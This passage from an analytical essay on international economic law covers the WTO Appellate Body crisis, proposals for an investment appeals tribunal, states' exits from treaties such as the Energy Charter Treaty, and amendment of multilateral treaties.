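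The United States had a strong argument from original intent, because exporting countries had asked for a ban on zeroing during the negotiations but did not obtain an explicit one. It also had an argument from the text. Under the agreement's special rule for anti-dumping cases, when a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must uphold a government that relied on any of them. Between 2005 and 2007, three panels in succession accepted the American position on reviews, and the Appellate Body reversed all three. The third panel had openly declined to follow the earlier appeal rulings, and the Appellate Body responded with its "cogent reasons" rule. If three groups of trade specialists thought the American reading permissible, it is hard to see why the special rule did not protect it.

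The United States also tried to change the text. In 2007 the chair of the WTO's negotiations on trade rules circulated a draft that would have allowed zeroing in some situations, but many members objected and it went no further. The United States stopped zeroing in most original investigations in 2007 and in reviews in 2012. In 2019 a panel again departed from the Appellate Body and allowed zeroing in cases of targeted dumping, where an exporter charges much less to certain customers, regions or periods. Canada appealed, but the appeal has never been heard.

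Most members preferred the Appellate Body's reading, which fits what Stone Sweet and Brunell call majoritarian activism. The judges had given the exporting countries what they failed to get in the negotiations, and the United States needed those countries' consent to reverse that reading.

### The power that members never used

On paper, WTO members can overrule the Appellate Body. Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement gives ministers, or the General Council that acts for them between conferences, the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations. Adoption requires a three-fourths majority of the members, or 125 of 166. The council in charge of the trade agreement in question must first make a recommendation, and members may not use the power to get around the amendment procedure.

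WTO members have never adopted an interpretation this way. In 1999 the European Communities unsuccessfully requested one on how soon the winner of a dispute may retaliate if the loser has not complied. Members prefer to decide by consensus even where the rules allow a vote, so in practice one determined opponent can be enough to block an interpretation. But a vote would not have overturned the ban on zeroing, because the United States would have needed the support of 124 other members, and many had an interest in keeping the ban. The fact that members have never used this power is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They could use it to correct a ruling that most of them disliked, but Washington objected mainly to rulings that most of them liked or could live with.

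The Appellate Body found a less formal way to take members' views into account, and the United States objected to that too. In 2001 ministers had agreed that governments should normally leave at least six months between publishing a new technical regulation and applying it. When Indonesia challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes that took effect after three months, the United States replied that the ministers had not acted under Article IX:2. The Appellate Body agreed in 2012, but it treated their decision as a later agreement under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention and ruled against the United States on the point. The USTR considers this approach another breach of the rules because it bypasses the safeguards in Article IX:2. The USTR may be right, but if it is, members lose the only kind of joint interpretation they have ever agreed on.

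### How one member stopped the appeals

The Dispute Settlement Body appoints the Appellate Body's members by consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. His colleagues warned that linking reappointment to particular decisions would damage trust in members' independence. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. An appeal needs three members, and *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) records that only one remained in office after the terms of two others expired on 10 December 2019.

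Members had tried to meet the complaints that autumn. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a General Council decision that restated the 90-day limit, ruled out advisory opinions and declared that WTO rulings do not create precedent. Nearly every member could accept it. The United States refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had ignored the original versions of these rules and nobody had explained why it would obey them now. That is a reasonable worry about any correction that only repeats the text. But the United States was also turning down most of what it had asked for on procedure, which suggests that it cared more about the substance of rulings such as those on zeroing.

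The United States could disable the Appellate Body on its own, but it could not correct a ruling even with a hundred allies. A government in that position that thinks a regime has drifted is likely to disable the appeals body.

### The case for the Appellate Body

Defenders of the Appellate Body have answers to many of these complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* reports that they emphasise a shortage of resources, vague agreements, and the flexibility that any method of treaty interpretation leaves. The Appellate Body had to address every legal issue that a party raised on appeal. When the text was silent, it could not send the question back to the negotiators, and it would have filled the gap whether it found that the text allowed zeroing or that it did not. Trade cases had also grown much longer since negotiators chose the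 90-day limit.

Defenders of precedent point out that the WTO's own rules name security and predictability as aims of the system. Governments and companies plan around earlier rulings, and a panel that ignores those rulings encourages countries to litigate the same points again. One member of the Appellate Body wrote in a 2009 zeroing case that the argument had to end at some point.

Some critics doubt that Washington's objections were ever about law. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), posted on a trade law blog, calls the report "sophomoric" and argues that the Trump administration wanted the freedom to impose protectionist measures. It adds that the United States has lost more WTO cases than any other country. That count alone proves little, since a large importer that often uses anti-dumping duties will attract many complaints. The United States has also gained from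 the system. It has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the WTO had strong dispute settlement but weak rule-making, and that the strength of its courts had contributed to this imbalance. If she is right, part of the fault lies with the WTO's members. A legislature can answer a bad court ruling with a new statute, but WTO members had almost stopped producing new rules, so Appellate Body rulings usually stood.

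The strongest American complaint is about deadlines, because the text sets a limit with no exceptions. The complaint about precedent is weaker than it sounds, since the United States also cited earlier rulings when they helped its case. The dispute over zeroing depends on how judges should handle a question that negotiators left open because they could not agree, and the general rules on interpretation do not settle that.

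### Appeals into the void

A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so since December 2019 the losing side has been able to block a ruling by appealing to a body with no members. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". It has in effect given WTO members back the veto they gave up in 1995. The WTO's legal director told the Mail & Guardian that they had used it 25 times by September 2026, including four times in the previous year.

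The United States is among them. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The day before, it had blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 members to fill the vacancies. It did so for the 100th time on 25 September (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

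Governments seem less willing to start a WTO case that the loser can freeze, though some of the fall in cases may have other causes. Hillman counted nearly 600 requests in the first 25 years, or about 23 a year. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) counts 55 new cases in the almost seven years since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. It also quotes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, who calls it a myth that the system does not function. Some of the new disputes are very important, such as Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties, which members considered in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members also settle cases, or agree to accept a panel's ruling without appeal.

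In 2020 a group of members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under a clause in the WTO's rules that lets two members take a dispute to arbitration. Participants promise to use it for appeals in disputes with one another and not to appeal to the defunct Appellate Body. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hear each appeal. With Cambodia's accession the arrangement has 62 members that account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. They include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States or India. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join.

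The arrangement has decided two appeals in six years, one over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe and one over Chinese court orders that restrained patent owners from suing abroad. In the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, Okonjo-Iweala argues that the arrangement's success should be measured by its members' promise not to block rulings rather than by the number of appeals. This is partly convincing, since a losing government that cannot block a ruling has a reason to comply or settle. But the promise binds only governments willing to make it, so it does not cover disputes with the United States.

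The interim arrangement also shows that an appeals body can meet some of the American complaints. Its arbitrators must decide only what the dispute requires, may ask the parties to shorten their claims, and work to the 90-day limit, which they met in the Colombian case. In that case they also gave the rule that protects any permissible reading of the Anti-Dumping Agreement more weight than the Appellate Body had. Two cases are too few to show whether this restraint would last under a heavier workload.

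Talks on a permanent repair have produced little. In 2022 ministers set a deadline of the end of 2024. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, led informal talks and circulated a draft in February 2024 that left the question of appeals open. A week later, Guatemala had reportedly dismissed him. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) describes some progress under his successor, then a missed deadline and no reported movement on any issue since December 2024. Members converged only on better access for developing countries. Kanth's *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (2026) reports that hopes rose in April 2026 when Brazil's envoy became chair of the Dispute Settlement Body. By September, members had agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history. In October the United States objected to the chair summarising what members had said, according to Trade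 β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

### Two awards over one television station

Trade officials were arguing about an appeals body that was too strong, while investment officials were concerned that they had none. Their standard example is a pair of cases against the Czech Republic, one brought by the American businessman Ronald Lauder and the other by CME, a Dutch company he controlled. CME had invested in TV Nova, the country's first private national television station, and lost the business in 1999 when its Czech partner broke with it. Lauder sued under the US-Czech treaty and CME under the Dutch-Czech treaty. Both blamed the broadcasting regulator, which had pressed them in 1996 to change the contracts that protected their position.

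On 3 September 2001 a tribunal in London found one breach, from 1993, and awarded Lauder nothing. Ten days later a tribunal in Stockholm held that the regulator had destroyed the value of CME's investment. Its award was the one that cost the Czech government as much as its health budget. Neither case was brought under the ICSID Convention, so even annulment was unavailable. The Czech government asked a Swedish court to set aside the Stockholm award, on the narrow grounds that Swedish law allows, and lost.

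An appeals body might not have helped. The two treaties made similar promises, and the tribunals disagreed mainly over what had caused the loss. The London arbitrators blamed the Czech partner, while the Stockholm arbitrators blamed the regulator. Appeals judges usually defer to a tribunal on such questions. Having the same arbitrators hear both cases would have been a simpler solution, but the Czech government had declined it. Brookings points to a different cause: tribunals readily accept shareholders' claims for harm to their company, so investors can choose among several treaties. An appeals body could reduce this only if its judges rejected such claims.

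The better argument for an appeals body is that tribunals have given opposite answers to similar legal questions about what a treaty means, as in the two SGS cases and the disputes over Argentina's emergency clause.

### The European and United Nations proposals

The EU has promoted a two-tier investment court since 2015 and has written it into agreements with Canada, Singapore and Vietnam, among others. Under the agreement with Canada, governments would appoint a standing tribunal, and three of its members would hear each case in rotation. An appellate tribunal could correct errors of law, manifest errors of fact, and the defects that justify annulment under the ICSID Convention. As of 2026 these provisions were still not in force, so nobody knows how such a court would behave.

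Mondaq's *Investment Arbitration* gives the arguments for and against an investment court with permanent judges and an appeal. Supporters expect that permanent judges, assigned at random, would have less reason than arbitrators to please whoever might appoint them next, and that an appeal would make awards more consistent. The main objection is that governments would choose all the judges even though they would nearly always be the defendants, while investors would have no say. In an ordinary international court, every state that appoints judges may be either a claimant or a defendant. Some governments may see their control over appointments as an advantage, since judges chosen by states are less likely to drift in the investors' favour.

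UNCITRAL's Working Group III, which has been working on investment arbitration since 2017, is trying to do the same for the whole world. In September 2025 it decided to draft separate statutes for a first-instance tribunal and an appellate tribunal, so that a state could join either or both. The latest draft of the appellate statute from UNCITRAL dates from October 2025. It would work like this:

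1. The losing side has 120 days to appeal, and the award is not binding in the meantime.
2. Three judges, none of them from the investor's country or the state it has sued, hear the case.
3. They may correct any error of law, a manifest error about the facts, or a serious defect in the procedure.
4. They uphold, modify or reverse the award, within 180 days of the last submission unless they give reasons for a delay. If they reverse it, they may send the case back to a tribunal.

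Much of this is still undecided. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026), on a meeting in Vienna that March, records disagreement over whether the tribunal should hear disputes about contracts and national laws as well as treaties. Delegates also debated how many states must ratify before the first-instance tribunal could start work. Some wanted 10 to 30 so that it could start soon, while others wanted 60, 75 or more so that a small group could not choose the judges for everyone who joined later. Delegates agreed that none of this commits any government to create or join either body.

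The hardest question is how an appeals body could cover existing treaties. Delegates favoured letting each state list the treaties it wants covered, with an appeal becoming the only remedy when both parties to a treaty have listed it. In the television case, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United States would all have had to join and list both treaties. ICSID awards pose a further problem because the convention forbids appeals, and every party would have to ratify an amendment. Willing states could instead change the convention only among themselves, though the ICSID secretariat took no view on whether that would be lawful.

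In July 2026 the Commission finished two other reforms, an advisory centre for poorer states and a set of procedural rules, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. It did not finish the appellate statute. In August Singapore announced that it would bid to host the proposed investment tribunal, according to CNA's *Singapore to put forward bid to host international tribunal for investment disputes* (2026). The working group plans to return to both statutes in January 2027 and hopes to complete them that March, which looks optimistic given how much is unsettled.

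### How governments could answer the judges

The investment statute's drafters can learn from the WTO's experience, and some delegations in Vienna raised the risk of judicial overreach. The text already gives states a power that WTO members lacked in practice. Under Article 24(3), a joint interpretation by the "Contracting Parties" would bind the judges. For an ordinary investment treaty, this would probably need only two signatures, compared with 125 votes at the WTO.

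The draft's wording may prevent two governments from correcting the reading of their own treaty. Elsewhere in the draft, "Contracting Parties" means all the states that have joined the tribunal. If it means the same here, the two governments would need every other member to sign, which would bring back the difficulty of getting unanimous agreement. The drafters probably mean the parties to the investment treaty, and a few more words would make that clear. They also set no limit on when a joint interpretation can be issued. A government that has lost at first instance could ask its treaty partner for one and present it to the appeal judges, which would revive the objection that investors made to the NAFTA note of 2001.

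The draft's rules on appointments differ from the WTO's. Judges would serve nine years, except for half of the first group, chosen by lot, who would serve six. They could not be reappointed, so a government could not punish a judge by refusing a second term. Only their fellow judges could remove them, by a three-quarters vote. States would elect new judges by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block appointments until the bench was empty, as the United States did at the WTO. People who see judges as agents would lose a useful control under these rules, while those who see judges as trustees would gain protection for the independence that makes the court worth having. Governments could still influence the court through elections, but only slowly, because half the bench would change after six years and the other half three years later.

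The draft is less helpful on precedent. It makes a decision binding on the parties to the dispute but does not mention later cases, much as the WTO's rules did in 1995. Judges will have to decide how far to follow earlier rulings. If they want consistency, which is the tribunal's purpose, they will probably create something like the "cogent reasons" rule. States that want a different rule would do better to write it into the draft now. For instance, they could let a later panel depart from an earlier ruling if it explains why, or require a larger panel to hear any case in which a party asks for such a departure.

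Governments could also see a ruling before it becomes final. UNCITRAL reports that some investment treaties let either side ask the tribunal to circulate a draft award, on which the investor and all the treaty's parties may comment. At the WTO, panels show the disputing members an interim report, but the Appellate Body never did. In 2002 the United States and Chile proposed that it do so, and that the two sides be allowed to delete findings they both considered unnecessary. The proposal failed because other members feared it would weaken the rulings. Reviewing drafts adds weeks to a case and gives governments another chance to put pressure on judges. But a party can point out a misreading while the judges can still fix it without reversing themselves, and because the investor can comment too, the process is fairer than a note that ministers agree on alone. The UNCITRAL draft does not provide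 for such reviews.

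## What can states achieve by ending or leaving a treaty?

A government that cannot persuade its treaty partners or the judges can still leave, usually without anyone else's consent. Leaving therefore appeals most to a state that keeps losing the argument inside the regime. How much it achieves depends on which obligations still bind the state after it leaves.

### The rules on leaving

Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. Withdrawal, or denunciation, ends it only for the party that leaves, unless the treaty has just two parties, in which case it ends for both. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows termination or withdrawal in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If all the parties agree, they can therefore end even a treaty of unlimited duration and waive its notice period.

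Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may leave one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces this vague wording to a split among the drafters. One proposed sorting treaties by type, so that a state could leave a trade treaty or an alliance but not a treaty on borders or disarmament, but his colleagues could not agree on which types belonged in each group.

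North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by announcing that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the omission was deliberate, since the negotiators had put an exit clause in the covenant's optional protocol. It added that the rights belong to a country's people, so a government cannot take them away by leaving. The UN Secretary-General said that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have given in, and in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report.

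Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty has no further duties under it unless the treaty provides otherwise, but it remains responsible for breaches committed before its exit takes effect. Under Article 43, it also keeps any duty that binds it through customary law. When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept jurisdiction over what the government had done before then.

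Under international law, it largely doesn't matter who within a government decides to end or leave a treaty. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) reports that only 43 of 190 written constitutions mention leaving treaties, and that 39 of those require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. In most other countries, the executive has acted alone. A foreign minister may therefore be able to withdraw by letter from a treaty that the country needed a parliamentary vote to join.

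### Why changed circumstances rarely help

A state with no convenient way to leave a treaty may argue that circumstances have changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot use the argument if the treaty establishes a border or if the state's own breach caused the change.

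Hungary invoked a fundamental change of circumstances to justify ending the 1977 treaty on the Danube dams, arguing among other things that environmental knowledge had advanced since then. The ICJ rejected the argument, finding that such developments were not "completely unforeseen" and that the treaty had provisions for accommodating change. In a rare success for this kind of argument, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 1998 that the break-up of Yugoslavia and the war there justified suspending a trade agreement.

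In *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, the Energy Charter Secretariat applies the test to the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty that many European governments came to see as an obstacle to climate policy. The secretariat has an interest in keeping members, but its doubts that the test is met are well founded. The treaty's preamble, written in 1994, refers to the UN climate convention of 1992, so its parties can hardly claim that nobody foresaw climate policy. They may not have foreseen how strict it would become, but a court would also have to find that this had transformed their duties under the treaty, and higher costs alone would not be enough.

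### What studies of exit clauses find

Most states do not need these doctrines because their treaties have exit clauses. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found such clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, so the figures are a weaker guide to treaties with many parties.

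The usual notice period for withdrawal is six or twelve months. Finke found that a four-month period ranked at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau had data, so roughly seven in ten required at least that much notice. Few withdrawal clauses require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties often do, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough.

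If a treaty imposes a longer wait, the government that wanted to leave may lose office before the exit takes effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change bars withdrawal for its first three years and then requires a year's notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020. The United States was out for just 107 days before Trump's successor brought it back, and Huikuri (2023) uses the case to show how much exit clauses matter. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump returned to office, so his second withdrawal took a year.

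States leave treaties more often than is commonly assumed. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, at a fairly steady rate. They involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined, an average of about eight withdrawals for each treaty that any state left. Many were routine, because a state that joins an updated labour or shipping convention often has to leave the old one. The total therefore overstates how often governments leave in protest.

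### The Energy Charter Treaty

After the Cold War, Western Europe wanted energy from the former Soviet republics, which needed foreign capital to produce it. The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in Lisbon in December 1994 and in force since April 1998, was meant to reassure investors. It requires governments to treat them fairly and compensate them for expropriation, and Article 26 lets them take a government to arbitration. Western European governments mostly expected their companies to use it in the east.

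Many companies used the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) to bring claims against Western European governments. Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) counts 162 known cases by December 2023, about 70% of them brought by an investor from one EU country against another. Spain faced dozens of claims for cutting the support it had promised to solar and wind farms. Other investors challenged limits on coal, oil and gas. Campaigners came to see the treaty as protecting fossil fuels, although the claimants in the Spanish cases had invested in the clean energy that governments wanted.

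Talks on modernising the treaty began in November 2017 and produced an agreed text only on 3 December 2024. The text replaces the open-ended promise of fair treatment with a closed list of breaches, provides that genuine climate measures are generally not expropriation, and removes arbitration between EU members. The amendments will enter into force once three quarters of the parties ratify them, and only for parties that have ratified. Slovakia and Croatia ratified in 2026, and some parties already apply the text provisionally.

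Several governments had lost patience long before that. France, Germany and Poland gave notice in December 2022. Members that wanted to leave and members that wanted the new text then blocked each other, until a compromise in 2024 let the EU leave while remaining members could support modernisation. The Council's statement, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), presents this as a model of balance. A selection of exits, with dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* and the Energy Charter Secretariat, shows how far the effects extend:

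| Party | Notice | Exit takes effect | Existing investments protected until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2014 | January 2016 | 2036 |
| France | December 2022 | December 2023 | 2043 |
| Spain | April 2024 | April 2025 | 2045 |
| European Union | June 2024 | June 2025 | 2045 |
| Lithuania | August 2025 | August 2026 | 2046 |
| Sweden | October 2026 | October 2027 | 2047 |

Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria and Moldova also gave notice of withdrawal in 2026, despite the treaty's reform. All five, and Sweden, were on Aceris Law's list of 30 states that should have begun applying the modernised text provisionally in September 2025.

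### Twenty more years

The last column of the table comes from Article 47(3), the treaty's survival clause. For 20 years after a state leaves, the treaty still protects investments that foreigners had made there by the date of exit. The purpose is reasonable, because a power station takes decades to pay for itself and investors would put less trust in a promise that the government could cancel at a year's notice. But the clause preserves both the treaty's text and whatever interpretation tribunals have given it.

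Leaving the treaty did not protect Italy from being sued. Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim against Italy in 2017, after its withdrawal had taken effect, because the government had refused a permit for an offshore field. In 2022 a tribunal awarded the company €190 million. An annulment committee cancelled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment, not because Italy had left.

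Fossil fuels drove many of the exits, but because of the survival clause, a government that left could have to protect existing coal and gas projects for several years longer than one that stayed and accepted the reform. Under the modernised text, existing fossil fuel investments in the EU lose protection within ten years of the new rule taking effect, and by the end of 2040 at the latest. A state that left in 2025 without accepting that text must protect them under the old terms until 2045. France could not have relied on the faster route in 2022, because it was uncertain whether the parties would ever adopt the reform. Leaving also ended protection for all new energy investments.

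### Can some parties switch off a survival clause?

The parties to a treaty can delete its survival clause if they all agree, just as they can end the treaty. The EU members wanted to delete the clause without Japan, Turkey, Switzerland and the other parties. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties change a treaty between themselves. If the treaty neither provides for nor prohibits such a change, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and duties or alter a provision essential to the purpose of the whole treaty. The parties making the change must also notify the others.

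The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in *Komstroy* (2021) that Article 26 does not apply to disputes between an investor from one member state and another member state, but tribunals kept hearing such claims. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) argued for an agreement among the members. Governments issued a declaration in June 2024, and on 18 February 2026 the EU and all of its 27 members except Hungary signed a treaty.

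The text, attached to the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025), is framed mostly as an interpretation. The parties declare that Article 26 "cannot and never could" support arbitration between them, and that the survival clause therefore never covered such claims. Because an interpretation applies from the treaty's first day, it would cover pending cases and countries such as Italy that had already left. The parties also state that neither provision applies between them, which a tribunal that rejects the interpretation could treat as something closer to a modification.

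As an interpretation, the agreement falls short of Article 31(3) because not all the treaty's parties support it, the same problem as with the 27 governments' statement on migration. The members also argue that they negotiated the treaty as part of the EU's external energy policy and never meant it to govern relations among themselves. This is historically plausible, but the treaty has no clause excluding those relations, even though European negotiators often put one in other treaties.

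The agreement seems easier to defend as a modification under Article 41. Each state owes the treaty's investment duties to other states individually, so Japan loses none of its own rights if a German company can no longer sue Sweden. Opponents rely on Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty, under which another agreement between parties cannot take away investment protection that is more favourable to the investor. If Article 16 prohibits such a modification, the states cannot use Article 41. Opponents can also argue that Article 41 applies only to "parties", and Germany was no longer a party when it signed.

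A survival clause would still protect investors when one government leaves the treaty on its own, so investors go too far when they argue that the clause is worthless if the governments it restrains can delete it. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not clearly help them either, because it preserves rights "of the parties", and the International Law Commission explained when drafting it that it was not dealing with the vested interests of individuals. An agreement between governments to delete the clause probably has its best chance against claims that nobody has yet filed. It is weakest where an investor has already accepted the government's offer to arbitrate.

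### What tribunals and courts have done so far

Before 2026, most tribunals rejected the argument that EU law had removed their jurisdiction. A tribunal seated in Stockholm accepted it in 2022, in *Green Power v. Spain*, largely because its seat was in the EU, which made EU law relevant.

Courts outside the EU have tended to side with the investors. In January 2026 a Singapore court upheld an award of £183 million against Poland over a coal project. According to Mondaq's *Singapore Court Upholds Intra-EU ECT Arbitration Award, Dismisses Objections Based On Komstroy*, the court reasoned that EU law has priority only within the EU's own system, and it also relied on Article 16. Switzerland's highest court rejected a similar objection from Spain in 2024.

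On the day governments signed the new agreement, an ICSID committee refused to annul an award against Romania over its renewable energy support scheme. According to Mondaq's *LSG Building Solutions v. Romania*, the committee considered only whether the tribunal's view of its jurisdiction was tenable, not whether it was right.

None of these rulings applied the 2026 agreement, which entered into force between Germany and Sweden on 25 June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) lists France as joining in July and Bulgaria in September. Two pending cases could test the agreement. ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary is suing the Netherlands over the Groningen gas field, and ArcelorMittal, a Luxembourg steel company, is suing Italy. But Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Italy were not among the early ratifiers, so a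 tribunal could avoid ruling on the agreement's effect by holding that it does not yet bind them.

The agreement may work even if tribunals resist it, because a company that wins an award must still collect the money. Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy* predicts that new claims will face objections at every stage and raises the possibility that investors will turn to contracts, national courts and insurance. The agreement does not help states against investors from outside the EU. In September 2026 an American judge ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million on an award that a Japanese company had won, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*.

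The remaining option is to persuade the other countries to drop the survival clause. The International Institute for Sustainable Development has drafted a model agreement that would delete the clause between the EU's members and any non-EU country that agrees. That country's companies would lose protection for their investments in the EU, and EU companies would lose the same protection for their investments in that country.

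### Ending treaties together and ending them alone

EU members had an easier task ending their bilateral investment treaties with each other. In *Achmea* (2018), the Court of Justice found arbitration clauses in such treaties incompatible with EU law. In May 2020, 23 members signed a single agreement ending more than 120 of them. Because both parties to each treaty had signed, they could end it by consent under Article 54 and did not need Article 41. They also cancelled the survival clauses, including those still running under treaties that had ended earlier. Awards in cases that finished before *Achmea* stayed valid, and some investors with pending claims could ask for a negotiated settlement.

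India, by contrast, acted alone. In 2011 a tribunal awarded White Industries, an Australian mining company, about A$4 million because Indian courts had taken so long over its case. The treaty between India and Australia did not contain the promise that India had broken, so the tribunal imported it from India's treaty with Kuwait through a most-favoured-nation clause. More claims followed, and in 2016 and 2017 India sent termination notices to 58 countries. India could end the treaties without the other countries' agreement, but it could not cancel the survival clauses without it. Those clauses usually protect existing investments for ten or fifteen years after termination, so an investor who arrived before then can still sue under the wording India objected to.

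India hoped its partners would sign new treaties based on its 2015 model, which requires an investor to spend five years in local courts before going to arbitration. Only a handful did so in the following years, including Belarus, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and India cut that period to three years for the Emirates. Partners had little reason to hurry while the old treaties still protected their companies' existing investments.

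The effect on investment is hard to isolate. Survival clauses keep existing projects covered, so any loss would show up first in new ones. Inflows to India rose to a record in 2020 and then fell sharply, but neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of what treaties do. Poulsen reviewed surveys in which few investors paid attention to investment treaties, which suggests that the loss is modest. It could be larger in energy and mining, where companies commit large sums for decades and cannot move their assets.

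### When others refuse to accept an exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on the same grounds as the ABM Treaty did, but with three months' notice instead of six. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked for a special inspection, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

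Other governments questioned whether a state can count notice it gave ten years earlier, and whether North Korea had properly informed every party of its reasons, but they never reached a common position. The chair of a treaty meeting that spring kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide whether it was still a member. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Finke notes that the United States still treats North Korea as a party in breach.

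This refusal has had some legal value, because it denies North Korea an undisputed exit and supports the charge that it broke the treaty while it was undoubtedly bound. But it did not bring the inspectors back. North Korea had yielded over the human rights covenant, where legal advice was against it and staying required little more than an occasional report, but it did not yield over nuclear weapons, although its legal case was better. The other parties' view of an exit seems to matter most when the departing state does not much care about leaving.

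### What exit can do that interpretation cannot

Exit can free a state from an obligation that the text states clearly, as it freed the United States from the limits on missile defence. It can also bypass a veto. According to Helfer, at the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities left the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new WTO agreements as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package or lose their trading rights with the two largest markets. No amendment rule would have produced this result, and few other states could have achieved it.

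A state can change a treaty regime by threatening to leave or by leaving temporarily. The United States quit the ILO and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after pressing for changes. In *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law*, Averell Schmidt argues that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty to keep cooperation going. He also finds that withdrawal damages the departing state's relations with the other members, which hinders the development of other treaties.

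Exit may also fail to remove the rule that prompted it. In the late 1990s Jamaica, Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago left human rights procedures whose delays made it almost impossible to execute anyone. Trinidad hanged ten people in the months after its exit in 1999 and has hanged nobody since. The main obstacle was a 1993 ruling by the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Jamaica and Trinidad but not Guyana. The ruling applied Jamaica's own constitution, so leaving the procedures did not overturn it.

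A departing state gives up the provisions it liked along with the one it disliked, and its companies lose protection for new investments abroad. It usually loses its vote as well, as Japan did when it left the whaling convention in 2019. Losing the vote is especially awkward when a survival clause leaves the state open to claims. Italy must answer claims under the Energy Charter Treaty until 2036, but it can no longer take part when the parties agree on what the treaty means.

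## When does renegotiation succeed?

Renegotiation lets a government change the provisions it dislikes without giving up the rest of the treaty, but only if the other parties agree.

### Two versions of one treaty

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. They can also replace it, since Article 59 ends a treaty if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and intend the new one to govern. This is simple with two parties, because the treaty changes only if both accept the new text.

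Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs amendments to multilateral treaties that lack their own amendment rules. Every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The original text still governs relations between those parties and the ones that do not. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins after the amendment takes effect is bound by the amended treaty, but must apply the original in its dealings with parties that have not accepted the amendment.

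Suppose 30 of a treaty's 50 parties (60%) ratify an amendment. The new text applies only between states that have both ratified it, so it governs 435 of the 1,225 pairs of parties, or 36%. This is untidy but workable for duties that states owe each other in pairs, such as extradition. It is much harder if the treaty governs a single institution, because a council cannot vote under two sets of rules at once.

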